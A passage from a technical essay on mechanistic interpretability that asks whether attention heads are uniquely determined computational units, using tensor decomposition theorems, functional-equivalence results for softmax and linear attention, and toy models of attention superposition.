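| Mixed head 2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | $e_1(e_2-e_1)^\top$ | 0.2 |

Both pairs write 1.6 in total. The same freedom exists when two heads read the same direction, as in the opening example.

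The rank limit also excludes nothing if the task fixes what the layer must do only within a subspace of the residual stream whose dimension $m$ is no larger than $d_{\text{head}}$, because every mixture restricted to that subspace has rank at most $m$. This may help explain why the models in *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* did not all split the computation between heads in the same way.

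### When the heads are the only answer

De Lathauwer's theorem generalizes the example with $e_1e_1^\top$ and $e_2e_2^\top$. Placing the heads' output matrices side by side gives a matrix $O$, and stacking their value matrices on top of each other gives a matrix $V$. In ordinary multi-head attention $H\times d_{\text{head}}=d$, so both are $d\times d$. If $O$ and $V$ are invertible and no two patterns are proportional, the theorem's conditions hold, so the heads are the only way to write $T$ as $H$ blocks of rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$. This is true even if patterns can have negative weights, because the theorem doesn't restrict signs.

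The proof also provides a way to find the heads. Choose two pairs of positions, $(i,j)$ and $(k,l)$, and compare the matrices that connect them:

$$M_{ij}M_{kl}^{-1}=O\,D\,O^{-1}.$$

The diagonal matrix $D$ contains the ratio $A^h_{ij}/A^h_{kl}$ for each head, repeated $d_{\text{head}}$ times. The inverse exists because softmax weights are never zero. If the ratios differ between heads, each eigenspace is the set of directions that one head writes to. In the example, $M_{31}$ has 0.4 and 0.2 on its diagonal, and $M_{32}$ has 0.2 and 0.4. The ratio matrix therefore has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal, and its eigenvectors $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the heads' output directions. Someone who knew only the combined maps between positions could use this method to separate the heads.

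Since attention weights add up to one, two heads' patterns can only be proportional if they are equal. In that case, the layer's output depends only on the sum of the two OV circuits. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026), which studies when a layer's outputs determine its heads, therefore merges heads with identical score matrices. For frozen patterns, one text on which two heads attend differently is enough to keep their patterns from being proportional.

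The decomposition can be unique even when $V$ is singular. Domanov and De Lathauwer cite a result that, translated to attention, guarantees uniqueness if the patterns are linearly independent, $O$ is invertible, and no two heads read from exactly the same $d_{\text{head}}$-dimensional subspace. For random OV circuits, the dimension count from the previous section allows up to $(d-d_{\text{head}})^2$ blocks, provided the patterns are linearly independent. GPT-2 small has 12 heads of dimension 64 and a residual stream of 768, so the limit is $704^2$, or 495,616. The decomposition into twelve random heads of this size would still be unique in a residual stream of only 68 dimensions.

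These conclusions about attention are derived from theorems about tensors, not from experiments. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves a related result for someone who can choose a layer's inputs and observe its outputs. They can identify the heads, up to their order, if the heads' parameters lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces that together fill the space. When an input lies in one head's subspace, the other heads contribute nothing to the output, so each head can be studied separately. The block theorem doesn't require perpendicular subspaces, but it takes the frozen maps as given and doesn't cover the QK circuits.

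When $O$ is invertible, each head's contribution can be recovered even from a single summed output. Projecting the sum onto the directions that head $h$ writes to, along the directions of the other heads, returns the contribution of head $h$ exactly. In the example with $e_1e_1^\top$ and $e_2e_2^\top$, this means reading off one coordinate. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that no later linear map can recover a particular head's contribution once the layer has summed its heads. For the language model BERT-base, it puts the ambiguity at 704 degrees of freedom per token, 64 for each of the 11 other heads. The claim also seems to contradict the block theorem, but it concerns a single summed output, whereas the theorem uses the whole map from inputs to outputs. The paper does note that the heads' outputs and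 their sum generically determine each other when $H\times d_{\text{head}}=d$. The sum doesn't label which part came from which head, however, and a later layer can identify the parts only if its weights are adapted to $O$.

### Units that draw on several heads

A block with a single pattern cannot describe an attentional feature that uses several heads at once. For that we need a unit with its own mixture of patterns. Let unit $r$ read along a direction $v_r$, write along $u_r$, and combine the heads' patterns using weights $c_r(1),\dots,c_r(H)$. At position $i$ it adds

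$$u_r\sum_{j}\Big(\sum_h c_r(h)\,A^h_{ij}\Big)\,(v_r\cdot x_j).$$

The list of weights $c_r$ is the unit's head loading vector, a term from Jermyn and colleagues, whose multi-token transcoders learn features of this form with a nonlinear step after the reading direction. Without that step, a set of $R$ units reproduces the layer for all patterns when

$$\sum_{r=1}^{R}c_r(h)\,u_rv_r^\top=W^h\quad\text{for every head }h .$$

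This is the same as requiring that $\sum_r u_r\circ v_r\circ c_r$ equals the OV tensor, the $d\times d\times H$ tensor that stacks the heads' OV circuits. Each unit is then one term of a CP decomposition of that tensor. If the heads' patterns are linearly independent, linear units can reproduce the layer only in this way, because an error in one head's OV circuit could not cancel against errors in the others.

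*Tucker Attention* (Klein, Kusch and colleagues, 2026) uses this tensor to make attention layers smaller. Its construction directly gives one exact CP decomposition, because each OV circuit is a sum of $d_{\text{head}}$ outer products, one for each entry of the head's value vector. This decomposition has $H\times d_{\text{head}}=d$ terms, each loading on a single head. A Tucker decomposition is less informative, because in ordinary multi-head attention the spaces it determines can be as large as the tensor allows, with $H$ dimensions for the heads and $d$ each for reading and writing. When they are that large, we learn nothing from the decomposition about how the layer is divided.

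Could a different decomposition with $d$ terms combine heads? If $O$ and $V$ are invertible, it cannot. To see why, choose a number $f_h$ for each head and add up the OV circuits with those weights:

$$N_f=\sum_h f_hW^h=O\,D_f\,V .$$

Here $D_f$ is diagonal and repeats each $f_h$ once for each dimension of head $h$. If all the weights are one, the result is $N_1=OV$, which has rank $d$. A sum of fewer than $d$ outer products cannot equal it, so $d$ is the minimum number of terms.

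Now take any decomposition with exactly $d$ terms, and let the columns of $U$ be its output directions $u_r$. Since $N_1$ is invertible, $U$ must be as well, and we can write the ratio of the two sums in two ways:

$$N_fN_1^{-1}=O\,D_f\,O^{-1}=U\,\Lambda_f\,U^{-1},\qquad (\Lambda_f)_{rr}=\frac{\sum_h f_h\,c_r(h)}{\sum_h c_r(h)} .$$

When the weights $f_h$ are all different, the expression with $O$ implies that each eigenspace is the output space of one head. The expression with $U$ implies that each $u_r$ is an eigenvector, so each $u_r$ lies in the output space of a single head $g$ and has eigenvalue $f_g$. The formula for $(\Lambda_f)_{rr}$ must therefore equal $f_g$ for every choice of distinct weights, which is possible only if $c_r$ is zero for every head other than $g$.

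Every minimal decomposition therefore has only terms that belong to a single head. The only freedom left is how to split each OV circuit into $d_{\text{head}}$ outer products. The same holds for blocks of any size whose ranks add up to $d$, because we can split them into $d$ outer products and apply the result.

### Going beyond the minimum

A decomposition that contains a unit spanning several heads needs at least $d+1$ terms. A single extra term is enough to introduce units that correspond to nothing in the layer. With the OV circuits $e_1e_1^\top$ and $e_2e_2^\top$,

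$$\begin{aligned}&e_1\circ e_1\circ(1,0)+e_2\circ e_2\circ(0,1)\\&\quad=e_1\circ e_2\circ(1,1)+e_1\circ(e_1-e_2)\circ(1,0)+(e_2-e_1)\circ e_2\circ(0,1).\end{aligned}$$

The term $e_1\circ e_2\circ(1,1)$ describes both heads copying the second coordinate into the first. Neither head does this, and the other two terms cancel it. So an exact fit with more than $d$ terms is not evidence that heads work together. We need another criterion to choose among such fits, such as sparsity, meaning that few units are active at a time or that each unit has few effects.

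Different versions of sparsity can select different units. In the earlier "keep" example, where two heads served three phrases, both heads read the direction for "keep". Here are three exact decompositions of their OV circuits:

| Units | Loadings on heads 1 and 2 | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| One per head | (1, 0) | mind +3, bay −3, track +2 |
| | (0, 1) | mind −3, bay +3, track +2 |
| Two shared units | (1, −1) | mind +3, bay −3 |
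| | (1, 1) | track +2 |
| One per word | (3, −3) | mind +1 |
| | (−3, 3) | bay +1 |
| | (2, 2) | track +1 |

The decomposition with one unit per word matches the three rules that the heads implement, but a search for a minimal decomposition wouldn't return it because the tensor has rank two. If we require each unit to affect a single word, we get these three units. If we also penalise the number of units, "mind" and "bay" merge into one unit with a positive and a negative end. The OV circuits don't determine whether "mind" and "bay" are one feature or two. The minimal decompositions in this example include shared units only because both heads read the same direction, which makes $V$ singular.

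### Counting terms in GPT-2 small

Learned dictionaries usually contain far more units than the residual stream has dimensions. The multi-token transcoders of Jermyn and colleagues had 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. The uniqueness theorems stop much earlier. The OV tensor of a layer in GPT-2 small is $768\times768\times12$, so the k-ranks in Kruskal's condition are at most 768, 768 and 12. The condition can then cover at most

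$$R\le\frac{768+768+12-2}{2}=773$$

terms, only five more than the dimension of the residual stream. A bound that Domanov and De Lathauwer support with simulations on random tensors of smaller sizes would raise this to 777.

For random tensors, *Coupled tensor models for probability mass function estimation* (2025) notes that CP decompositions are in many cases unique for any number of terms below the generic rank, which is the rank of a typical tensor of the given size. Each term has 1,546 free parameters and the tensor has 7,077,888 entries, so with more than 4,578 terms there are more parameters than entries, and a typical sum can be written in infinitely many other ways with the same number of terms. A dictionary of 100,000 units would be more than twenty times this limit.

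According to *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (2024), the known efficient algorithms for finding the terms require the number of terms to be well below the point where the decomposition stops being unique. Jennrich's algorithm, which compares eigenvectors, handles generic $n\times n\times n$ tensors with up to $n$ terms.

An actual OV tensor with invertible $O$ and $V$ leaves even less room for a unique decomposition with cross-head units than a random tensor does. Domanov and De Lathauwer point out that a unique decomposition into blocks must be minimal, and the same is true of CP decompositions. The tensor has rank 768, so no decomposition with more than 768 terms can be unique, and those with exactly 768 terms contain no units that span heads. Therefore, no uniqueness theorem for exact CP decompositions can confirm a cross-head unit in such a layer from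 its OV circuits alone. Arguing for one requires further information, such as which inputs occur in real text and which units are active on them.

### Heads that share value matrices

Many newer models replace ordinary multi-head attention with grouped-query attention, in which heads in the same group share a key matrix and a value matrix but keep their own query and output matrices. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) uses the term multi-query attention for the case where all heads form a single group. Sharing saves memory because the model stores fewer keys and values for earlier tokens.

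It also means that $V$ contains repeated blocks and cannot be invertible. Klein and colleagues show that the heads together can read at most $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions per value matrix. In its default setup, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model they trained has 32 heads of dimension 64, eight value matrices and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, so its heads together read at most 512 dimensions.

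A singular $V$ would not by itself make the heads ambiguous, but heads that share a value matrix also fail the necessary condition of Domanov and De Lathauwer that mixing blocks must raise the rank. Two heads in the same group have OV circuits $O_1V_g$ and $O_2V_g$, and

$$w_1O_1V_g+w_2O_2V_g=(w_1O_1+w_2O_2)V_g$$

has rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$ for all weights. We can therefore mix the heads of a group freely. In the Llama example, any invertible $4\times4$ matrix turns the four heads of a group into four others with the same combined effect on the frozen patterns.

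The decomposition can still recover the groups under mild conditions. Suppose $O$ is invertible, the patterns are linearly independent, and the different value matrices read independent sets of directions. A mixture of heads from two groups then has rank $2d_{\text{head}}$, which is too high for a single head. We can identify which patterns belong to the same group, but not how the group's computation is divided among its heads. This ambiguity holds when we treat the patterns as fixed numbers. A real head also has to produce its pattern from a QK circuit on every input, which further restricts the possible divisions.

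Grouped-query attention changes the CP result too. If two heads share a reading direction $v$ and write along $o_1$ and $o_2$, then

$$o_1\circ v\circ(1,0)+o_2\circ v\circ(0,1)=o_1\circ v\circ(1,1)+(o_2-o_1)\circ v\circ(0,1).$$

Both sides have two terms, so a minimal decomposition can now contain a unit that spans heads. Such a unit may reflect only the shared value matrix.

More generally, when $O$ is invertible, a minimal decomposition can include a cross-head unit exactly when two heads read a common direction. The $d$ output directions $u_r$ are then independent, so we can isolate any one of them with a linear map. Applying this map to the tensor gives a matrix with one row per head, and each row lies in the space that head reads. Row $h$ for the isolated unit is $c_r(h)\,v_r^\top$, so $v_r$ must lie in the space read by every head that the unit loads on. Conversely, if two heads read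 a common direction, we can apply the rewriting above.

The same test applies to latent attention, another way to save memory, in which all heads compute their values from one compressed copy of the residual stream. Klein and colleagues trained versions of the Llama model with compressed copies of 128, 64 and 32 dimensions. Two heads of dimension 64 can read separate directions in a 128-dimensional copy, and would if those directions were chosen at random. In a 64-dimensional copy, heads that use all 64 of their dimensions read the same space, so we can mix them across the entire layer.

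### Nearly redundant heads

So far every decomposition has been exact. If we accept a small error, a short decomposition can include units that span heads even though $O$ and $V$ are invertible. Suppose head 1 has the OV circuit $e_1e_1^\top$ and head 2 has $qq^\top$, with $q=(1,\,0.1)$. The exact decomposition has two terms, one per head. The single term $e_1\circ e_1\circ(1,1)$ uses both heads equally, and its squared error is only about 1% of the tensor's sum of squared entries. A method designed to find short approximate descriptions would return this shared unit, which is reasonable here because the heads do almost the same thing.

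How often this happens depends on how close trained layers are to having a lower rank. Klein and colleagues stacked the QK circuits and the OV circuits of trained GPT-2 models into tensors and computed the singular values along each index. In ordinary multi-head attention, the singular values fell off similarly for heads, inputs and outputs, and they conclude that ranks far below 768 would be enough. There is weaker evidence from activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) links a low effective dimension to a high share of dead features (dictionary units that never activate). Dictionaries trained on attention outputs consistently had more dead features than those trained on the residual stream. This doesn't show that the weight matrices are close to singular, because outputs can occupy few dimensions simply because the inputs do.

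Klein and colleagues also trained GPT-2 from scratch with low ranks built in. One version restricted the heads to rank eight and the reading and writing directions to 128 dimensions. Compared with the ordinary model, its attention layers took up 15.7 megabytes instead of 56.6, and its validation loss was 2.868 instead of 2.861. The 12 OV circuits in each of its layers are mixtures of eight matrices, so the loading vectors of any minimal CP decomposition must lie in an eight-dimensional subspace of the 12-dimensional space of loadings. Any parts outside that subspace would have to cancel between terms, and the sum could then be written with fewer terms. A typical subspace of this kind contains no nonzero vector with fewer than five nonzero entries, so if the layer's subspace is typical, every unit in every minimal decomposition draws on at least five heads.

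Those units would not be unique, though. The core of the OV tensor has $8\times128\times128=131{,}072$ entries, and a CP term of that size has 262 free parameters. A typical core needs at least 501 terms. Together, these have more free parameters than the core has entries, so there are infinitely many minimal decompositions. The model was also trained under the rank restriction, so its layers are not direct evidence of how computation is divided within an ordinary GPT-2 layer.

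## When two sets of heads compute the same function

When attention patterns are frozen, we can mix heads that read the same directions, but a real head has to compute its pattern with its QK circuit. If a mixed head's pattern were the average of two other heads' patterns, one softmax would have to equal the average of two different softmaxes on every input. No QK circuit can do this, so there are fewer ways to rewrite a layer when its patterns depend on the input.

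### The equivalence theorem

Some changes to the weights never affect the output. We can reorder the heads. Inside a head, we can also choose any invertible $d_{\text{head}}\times d_{\text{head}}$ matrices $M$ and $N$ and replace

$$W_Q\to MW_Q,\qquad W_K\to M^{-\top}W_K,\qquad W_V\to NW_V,\qquad W_O\to W_ON^{-1}.$$

$M$ and $N$ cancel in the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, so both circuits stay the same. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists these symmetries, and *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proves that generically there are no others. The result holds for layers in which all QK circuits differ and every QK and OV circuit has rank $d_{\text{head}}$. If two such layers give the same output for every sequence of vectors of any length, they differ only in the order of their heads and the bases used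 inside them.

The function therefore determines each head's circuits, but not the matrices that make them up. A single row of $W_Q$ has no meaning by itself, because $M$ can replace it with another combination of the rows. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts $d_{\text{head}}^2$ undetermined query and key parameters per head. In a layer of GPT-2 small, that is 49,152 of the 1,179,648 query and key parameters, or about 4%. With a single head of dimension 768, half would be undetermined.

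The theorem also applies to grouped-query attention. Heads that share key and value matrices still have different QK circuits if their query matrices differ, so the function determines how computation is divided among the heads in a group, which the frozen patterns alone could not do.

### Why the heads separate

The proof depends on heads with different QK circuits being linearly independent, which means their outputs can sum to zero on every input only if all their OV circuits are zero. If two layers compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a larger layer whose output is always zero. A QK circuit that occurred in only one of the original layers would then need a zero OV circuit, which the rank condition rules out. Every QK circuit must therefore occur in both layers, with the same OV circuit.

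We can see why heads are independent from a probe used by Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*. Give the layer one token $q+u$ followed by $m$ copies of $q$, and read the output at the last position. In head $h$, let $r_h$ be the exponential of the difference between the scores of $q+u$ and $q$:

$$r_h=\exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top W^h_{QK}u}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

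The first token then receives the attention weight $r_h/(m+r_h)$, and the output is

$$y=\sum_h W^h_{OV}\,q+\sum_h\frac{r_h}{m+r_h}\,W^h_{OV}\,u .$$

If we treat $m$ as a continuous variable, the term for head $h$ grows without limit as $m$ approaches $-r_h$, and terms with different values of $r_h$ cannot cancel it. Random vectors $q$ and $u$ give different values of $r_h$ to heads with different QK circuits, so a sum that is always zero requires $W^h_{OV}u=0$ for almost every $u$, and hence $W^h_{OV}=0$.

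In the opening example, both heads read the first coordinate, which allowed another decomposition of the OV tensor. With $q=(1,1)$ and $u=(1,0)$, head 1 has $r_1=2$ and head 2 has $r_2=1$. Compared with a sequence of only $q$, the output changes by

$$\frac{2}{m+2}\,(0,1)+\frac{1}{m+1}\,(1,-1).$$

The two heads are distinct because their softmax denominators differ. A unit whose pattern is the average of their patterns would contain both denominators, but a softmax head has only one.

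Kim and Kim turn the probe into an algorithm for a layer with a single output number. With $H$ heads, $2H$ values of $m$ are enough to find every $r_h$, but not to match each $r_h$ to the one from the same head in the next probe. Kim and Kim therefore also probe sums of earlier directions. The logarithm of $r_h$ for $u+u'$ is the sum of the logarithms for $u$ and $u'$ only if both come from the same head. A layer with 12 different heads and 768 dimensions would take 28,311,529 queries of at most 25 tokens.

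### What the conditions exclude

The rank condition excludes heads with a zero OV circuit, whose QK circuit could be anything without affecting the output. It also ensures that $M$ and $N$ describe all the freedom in choosing the separate matrices. If $W_Q$ were zero, for example, $W_K$ could be arbitrary. A lower rank does not make the circuits themselves ambiguous, as long as the QK circuits differ and no OV circuit is zero.

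Random weights meet the conditions with probability one, but training could bring a layer close to an exception. The theorem also assumes that the layers agree on arbitrary input vectors. Kim and Kim show that agreement on three-token sequences is enough, but the tokens can still be any vectors, including ones that no text produces. If the residual stream stays within a subspace, the outputs determine only how the circuits act on that subspace.

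*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem for layers that may have different numbers of heads, and concludes that layers computing the same function must have the same number. So if 12 heads implement 30 attentional features in superposition, no 30-head layer that meets the theorem's conditions computes exactly the same function. A 30-head layer with one feature per head could only approximate the original, or match it on a restricted set of inputs.

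The 2026 paper's main addition concerns how the model represents token positions. Sinusoidal encodings add a fixed vector at each position, which shifts the inputs and leaves the theorem unchanged. Rotary encodings, which many current models use, rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position. The score between two tokens then contains a rotation $R$ that depends on their distance:

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top R\,W_K x_j .$$

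The matrix $M$ now cancels only if it commutes with these rotations. The rotations act on pairs of dimensions, each pair at its own frequency, so $M$ can only rotate and rescale each pair. For a head of dimension 64, $M$ then has 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. The function therefore also determines how much each frequency contributes to the score.

### Heads with identical QK circuits

Two heads with the same QK circuit have the same attention pattern on every input, so their OV circuits affect the output only through their sum. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* uses this case to show that multi-head attention is not identifiable in general. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses it to split one head into two, whose OV circuits are $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ times the original.

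Dividing a circuit into shares is only one possibility. Suppose that two heads of dimension one have the OV circuits $e_1e_1^\top$ and $e_2e_2^\top$. Their sum is the identity matrix, which we can also write as

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the original layer, each head copies one coordinate. In an alternative layer, one head copies the sum of the coordinates and the other copies their difference. Because both heads have the same attention pattern, the two layers give the same output on every input. Their outputs would differ on some inputs if the heads had different patterns. For two heads of dimension 64 whose OV circuits add up to a matrix of rank 128, the possible ways to split that matrix between the heads have $2\times64^2=8{,}192$ free parameters.

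Kim and Kim merge such heads and drop any merged head whose OV circuits add up to zero. The function then always determines the remaining heads, up to order. A merged head may therefore be easier to interpret than its parts. If one part copies a sum and the other a difference, that split may not correspond to anything in the layer's behaviour.

### Heads that nearly agree

Exact equality is unlikely in a trained network, but two heads may have almost the same pattern on real text. If $A^1$ and $A^2$ are their patterns, $\bar A$ is the average pattern, and $W^1$ and $W^2$ are their OV circuits, then

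$$A^1\otimes W^1+A^2\otimes W^2=\bar A\otimes(W^1+W^2)+\tfrac12(A^1-A^2)\otimes(W^1-W^2).$$

The sum of two heads' OV circuits has a large effect on the output, but the difference between the circuits affects it only in proportion to the difference between the heads' attention patterns. Suppose the tokens are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and head 1 attends to them with weights 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, while head 2 uses 0.41, 0.19 and 0.40. If head 1 copies the first coordinate, it writes 0.80. If head 2 copies it instead, it writes 0.81. Measuring the output to within 0.001 would therefore determine each head's share of the copying only to within 10 percentage points.

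Kim and Kim prove that the error in the recovered parameters is at most a constant times the error in the outputs, provided the heads are sufficiently separated and the output errors are small. They also construct a pair of heads to show that no single constant works for all heads whose QK circuits merely differ, so heads with different QK circuits can be identifiable in principle but poorly determined in practice.

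Interpretability researchers usually have the weights, so they don't need to infer from the outputs how a computation is split across heads. But training adjusts the weights through their effect on the outputs. If moving a computation from one head to another barely changes the loss, which head performs it may depend more on the random starting weights than on the task. This can happen even if the heads' QK circuits differ greatly in directions that rarely occur in the training data.

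### Attention without softmax

Linear attention, which some papers call lightning attention, uses the scores directly as weights. Its output is a polynomial in the inputs:

$$y_i=\sum_h\sum_j\left(x_i^\top W^h_{QK}x_j\right)W^h_{OV}x_j .$$

The attended token $x_j$ enters twice, once in the score and once in the value. We can collect the weights of all heads in an order-four tensor,

$$T_{abce}=\sum_h(W^h_{OV})_{ab}\,(W^h_{QK})_{ce},$$

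where $a$ is the output coordinate, $c$ is a coordinate of $x_i$, and $b$ and $e$ are coordinates of $x_j$. Since $x_{j,b}x_{j,e}=x_{j,e}x_{j,b}$, the outputs determine only the symmetrised tensor $T_{abce}+T_{aecb}$.

In a head without softmax, with $W_{QK}=q\,k^\top$ and $W_{OV}=o\,v^\top$, position $j$ contributes $o\,(q\cdot x_i)(k\cdot x_j)(v\cdot x_j)$, so swapping $k$ and $v$ doesn't change the output. For example, a head that attends to adjectives and copies whether they are negated computes the same function as one that attends to negated words and copies whether they are adjectives. With softmax, the two heads compute different functions because $k$ appears in an exponential and $v$ does not.

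In *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) show that this swap and rescaling are the only ways to change $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ in a single-head layer without changing its function, unless the layer always outputs zero. Rescaling means multiplying $W_{QK}$ by a number and dividing $W_{OV}$ by it. Softmax prevents this by making the attention weights add up to one. The swap requires both circuits to have rank one. Their theorem for deep linear attention, which also assumes a single head per layer, shows that generic networks have three kinds of freedom: rescaling layers, changing bases inside QK circuits, and changing the basis between consecutive layers.

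These theorems do not extend directly to several heads, because linear heads with different QK circuits need not be independent. A linear head with QK circuit $B+C$ and OV circuit $W$ computes the same function as two linear heads with QK circuits $B$ and $C$ and the same OV circuit $W$. If $B+C$ has rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$, even the number of heads is ambiguous. Softmax removes this ambiguity because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, not their sum.

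### Networks with several layers

Henry and colleagues conjectured that deep softmax attention is also generically identifiable once we express every layer's QK circuit in the coordinates of the original input and multiply all the value maps together. They checked two-layer networks numerically and found the expected number of independent parameters in each. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) still described the deep nonlinear case as open. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, October 2026) proved the conjecture for a class of normalisations that includes softmax.

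Konda's proof uses inputs whose tokens are almost equal, with differences of size $\varepsilon$. An attention layer changes the mean of the tokens by an amount of order $\varepsilon^2$ and shrinks the differences between them to order $\varepsilon^3$. The next layer therefore first affects the mean at order $\varepsilon^6$, and the one after it at order $\varepsilon^{18}$. Once the earlier layers are known, we can subtract their effect exactly and read off the next layer from the lowest remaining order. The fourth layer first appears at order $\varepsilon^{54}$, so exact identification would be of little use when measurements on these nearly equal tokens are noisy.

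There is also an exception when a layer's QK circuit is zero. Unmasked attention then averages all tokens equally, which makes every position identical. Later attention patterns have no effect because they only average copies of the same vector.

Konda's networks have one head per layer, no causal mask, and no skip connections, the additions that make up a transformer's residual stream. Shahverdi and colleagues point out that skip connections create further dependencies between layers. Tran and colleagues reported in their 2026 paper that no complete description of the symmetries across layers of deep models is known. Identification is easier if we can observe every layer's output, not just the final one. *Finite Probes Suffice* establishes generic identification for stacks of multi-head attention layers given this access.

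### Do identifiable heads make good units?

Tran and colleagues (2024) summarise the independence of heads by writing that "each individual head plays its own unique role". Several further claims would have to be true for this independence to imply that heads are the right units for interpretation.

The equivalence theorem compares softmax heads only with other softmax heads, so it doesn't establish whether another kind of unit could describe the layer equally well. A unit with a head loading vector, for instance, can use the difference between two attention patterns, which no softmax head can produce. The opening example shows that such units can reproduce a layer exactly.

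The inference also requires that an identifiable head does only one thing. The polysemantic head built earlier, which handles both adjectives and brackets, is a counterexample. It has dimension two and both its circuits have rank two, so it meets the theorem's conditions. If we give each job its own head, the bracket head scores every token zero at a noun and spreads its attention evenly. When the noun is the tenth token and one earlier token is an opening bracket, the bracket head adds a tenth of its usual output, which the original head would not add. This small side effect makes the function different under the theorem, but describing the head as two separate jobs may still be better for understanding the layer.

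Identifiability also does not imply that each computation happens in a single head. In the exclusive-or example, the two heads have different QK circuits, so we can identify both, but neither computes the exclusive-or on its own.

Finally, we might expect the right units to reappear when we train the same model again. Identifiability concerns networks with exactly the same function, but separate training runs usually produce slightly different functions. Tran and colleagues (2026) reset and retrained the first attention layer of trained models several times, keeping the other weights fixed. They then reordered the heads and changed their internal bases to align the resulting layers, and measured how much the loss rose along a straight line between two sets of weights. In six-layer image and text classifiers with four heads per layer, alignment reduced this rise to 7–12% of its original size.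 Reordering the heads alone reduced it to 62–91%.

This is some evidence that the retrained layers had similar heads, although the loss can be low along the line even if the two heads in a matched pair don't compute the same function. The fixed weights around the layer also limited what it could learn. When the researchers retrained entire models, they found low-loss lines only on small datasets, and not on ImageNet or the larger text datasets. Those failures don't show that the heads differed, because a better alignment might exist.

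## Toy models in which few heads carry many computations

Researchers choose a toy model's task, so they know what its heads should compute and can check whether those computations are spread across several heads. They can still misread the result, as happened with the first proposed example of attention superposition.

### Skip-trigrams

A skip-trigram is a rule such as "if 0 occurred earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4", written 0…1→4. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) trained one-layer transformers on random token sequences in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. The rules were "OV-incoherent", meaning they had the same earlier token but different current tokens and predictions, like 0…1→4 and 0…2→5. As with the "keep" phrases earlier, a single head cannot implement both rules without errors. When the data contained more such rules than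 the model had heads, the trained heads implemented them jointly, and in the published example at least two heads contributed to each rule.

Two months later the team had studied a simpler model and found a different explanation. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), two heads can implement a large number of these rules with zero loss. Head 1 always attends to the current token and predicts its completion, as if 0 had occurred. Head 2 attends to 0 if it is there and writes nothing. If 0 is missing, head 2 attends to the current token and cancels head 1:

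| Sequence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Change to the score of "4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | attends to 1, adds 6 | attends to 0, adds nothing | 6 |
| 7 … 1 | attends to 1, adds 6 | attends to 1, subtracts 6 | 0 |

Head 2 can do this because tokens compete for its attention. Suppose its attention score is 20 for the token 0, 10 for the current token and 0 for every other token. In a sequence of ten tokens, the softmax then puts more than 99.9% of the weight on the intended token in both rows. Another rule, such as 0…3→6, needs new entries in the OV circuits but no new head.

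The layer's two heads could therefore divide the work, with one predicting a completion and the other cancelling it unless 0 has occurred. In trained models the division was less clean, and each head handled a subset of the rules. Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description.

Two heads can also hold three rules in superposition, as in the "keep" example and a similar one in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024). Both examples use hand-set weights rather than trained ones, and a model that can reach zero loss by cancelling does not need a solution that also promotes wrong answers.

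Greenspan and Wynroe's "OV-coherent" toy model removed the conflict between endings and used several source tokens. Commenters objected that an unfamiliar algorithm had again been mistaken for superposition. Such algorithms are easy to miss if we describe each head as a list of skip-trigrams. Suppose a sequence starts with A or B, continues with C or D, and ends with Q. The next token is T after A C or B D, and F after A D or B C. No single earlier token helps predict whether the answer is T or F, so adding up skip-trigrams fails. Two heads solve the task through the same competition for attention. The first attends to B if it is present and writes nothing; otherwise it attends to C or D, writing T for C and F for D. The second does the same with A in place of B, but writes F for C and T for D.

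Superposition can also arise within a single head, because the head has too few dimensions rather than because the layer has too few heads. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), a single head of dimension five had to match between five and ten pairs of features. Most singular vectors still corresponded to one feature each, but the surplus features shared the smallest singular vector, where the model could confuse them.

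### Gated attention blocks

Researchers have tried to undo the sharing by training a replacement layer, the gated attention block. Each head of the block has an additional small query vector $\tilde q_i$ and key vector $\tilde k_j$, which form a gate on its attention pattern:

$$g^h_{ij}=\min\!\big(1,\max(0,\ \tilde q^h_i\cdot\tilde k^h_j)\big),\qquad A^h_{ij}\to g^h_{ij}A^h_{ij}.$$

The block learns to reproduce the original layer's outputs, with a penalty when several heads have open gates for the same pair of positions. The penalty is the 0.6-norm of the gates across heads, $\big(\sum_h (g^h_{ij})^{0.6}\big)^{1/0.6}$. One fully open gate gives a penalty of 1, while two half-open gates give 1.59, so training tends to leave a single head active for each pair. The block also has twice as many heads as the original, so that each rule can have its own head.

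In one test, the original model had four heads and five OV-incoherent skip-trigram rules. Four of the rules each had a head that gave the right completion even when the researchers zeroed any combination of the other heads. The remaining rule depended on all four heads. After training, the eight-head gated block implemented each rule with a single head. The method also worked on smaller trained models and on hand-built ones with superposition.

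The test doesn't show that the five separate rules were the original layer's units, because the block only has to match the layer's outputs. If the original heads use the cancelling algorithm, the block can replace it with one that needs no cancelling. The researchers also knew how many rules there were, and so how many heads would be enough, but in a language model they would have to guess. The gates act within one layer, so they cannot separate a computation that heads in different layers share.

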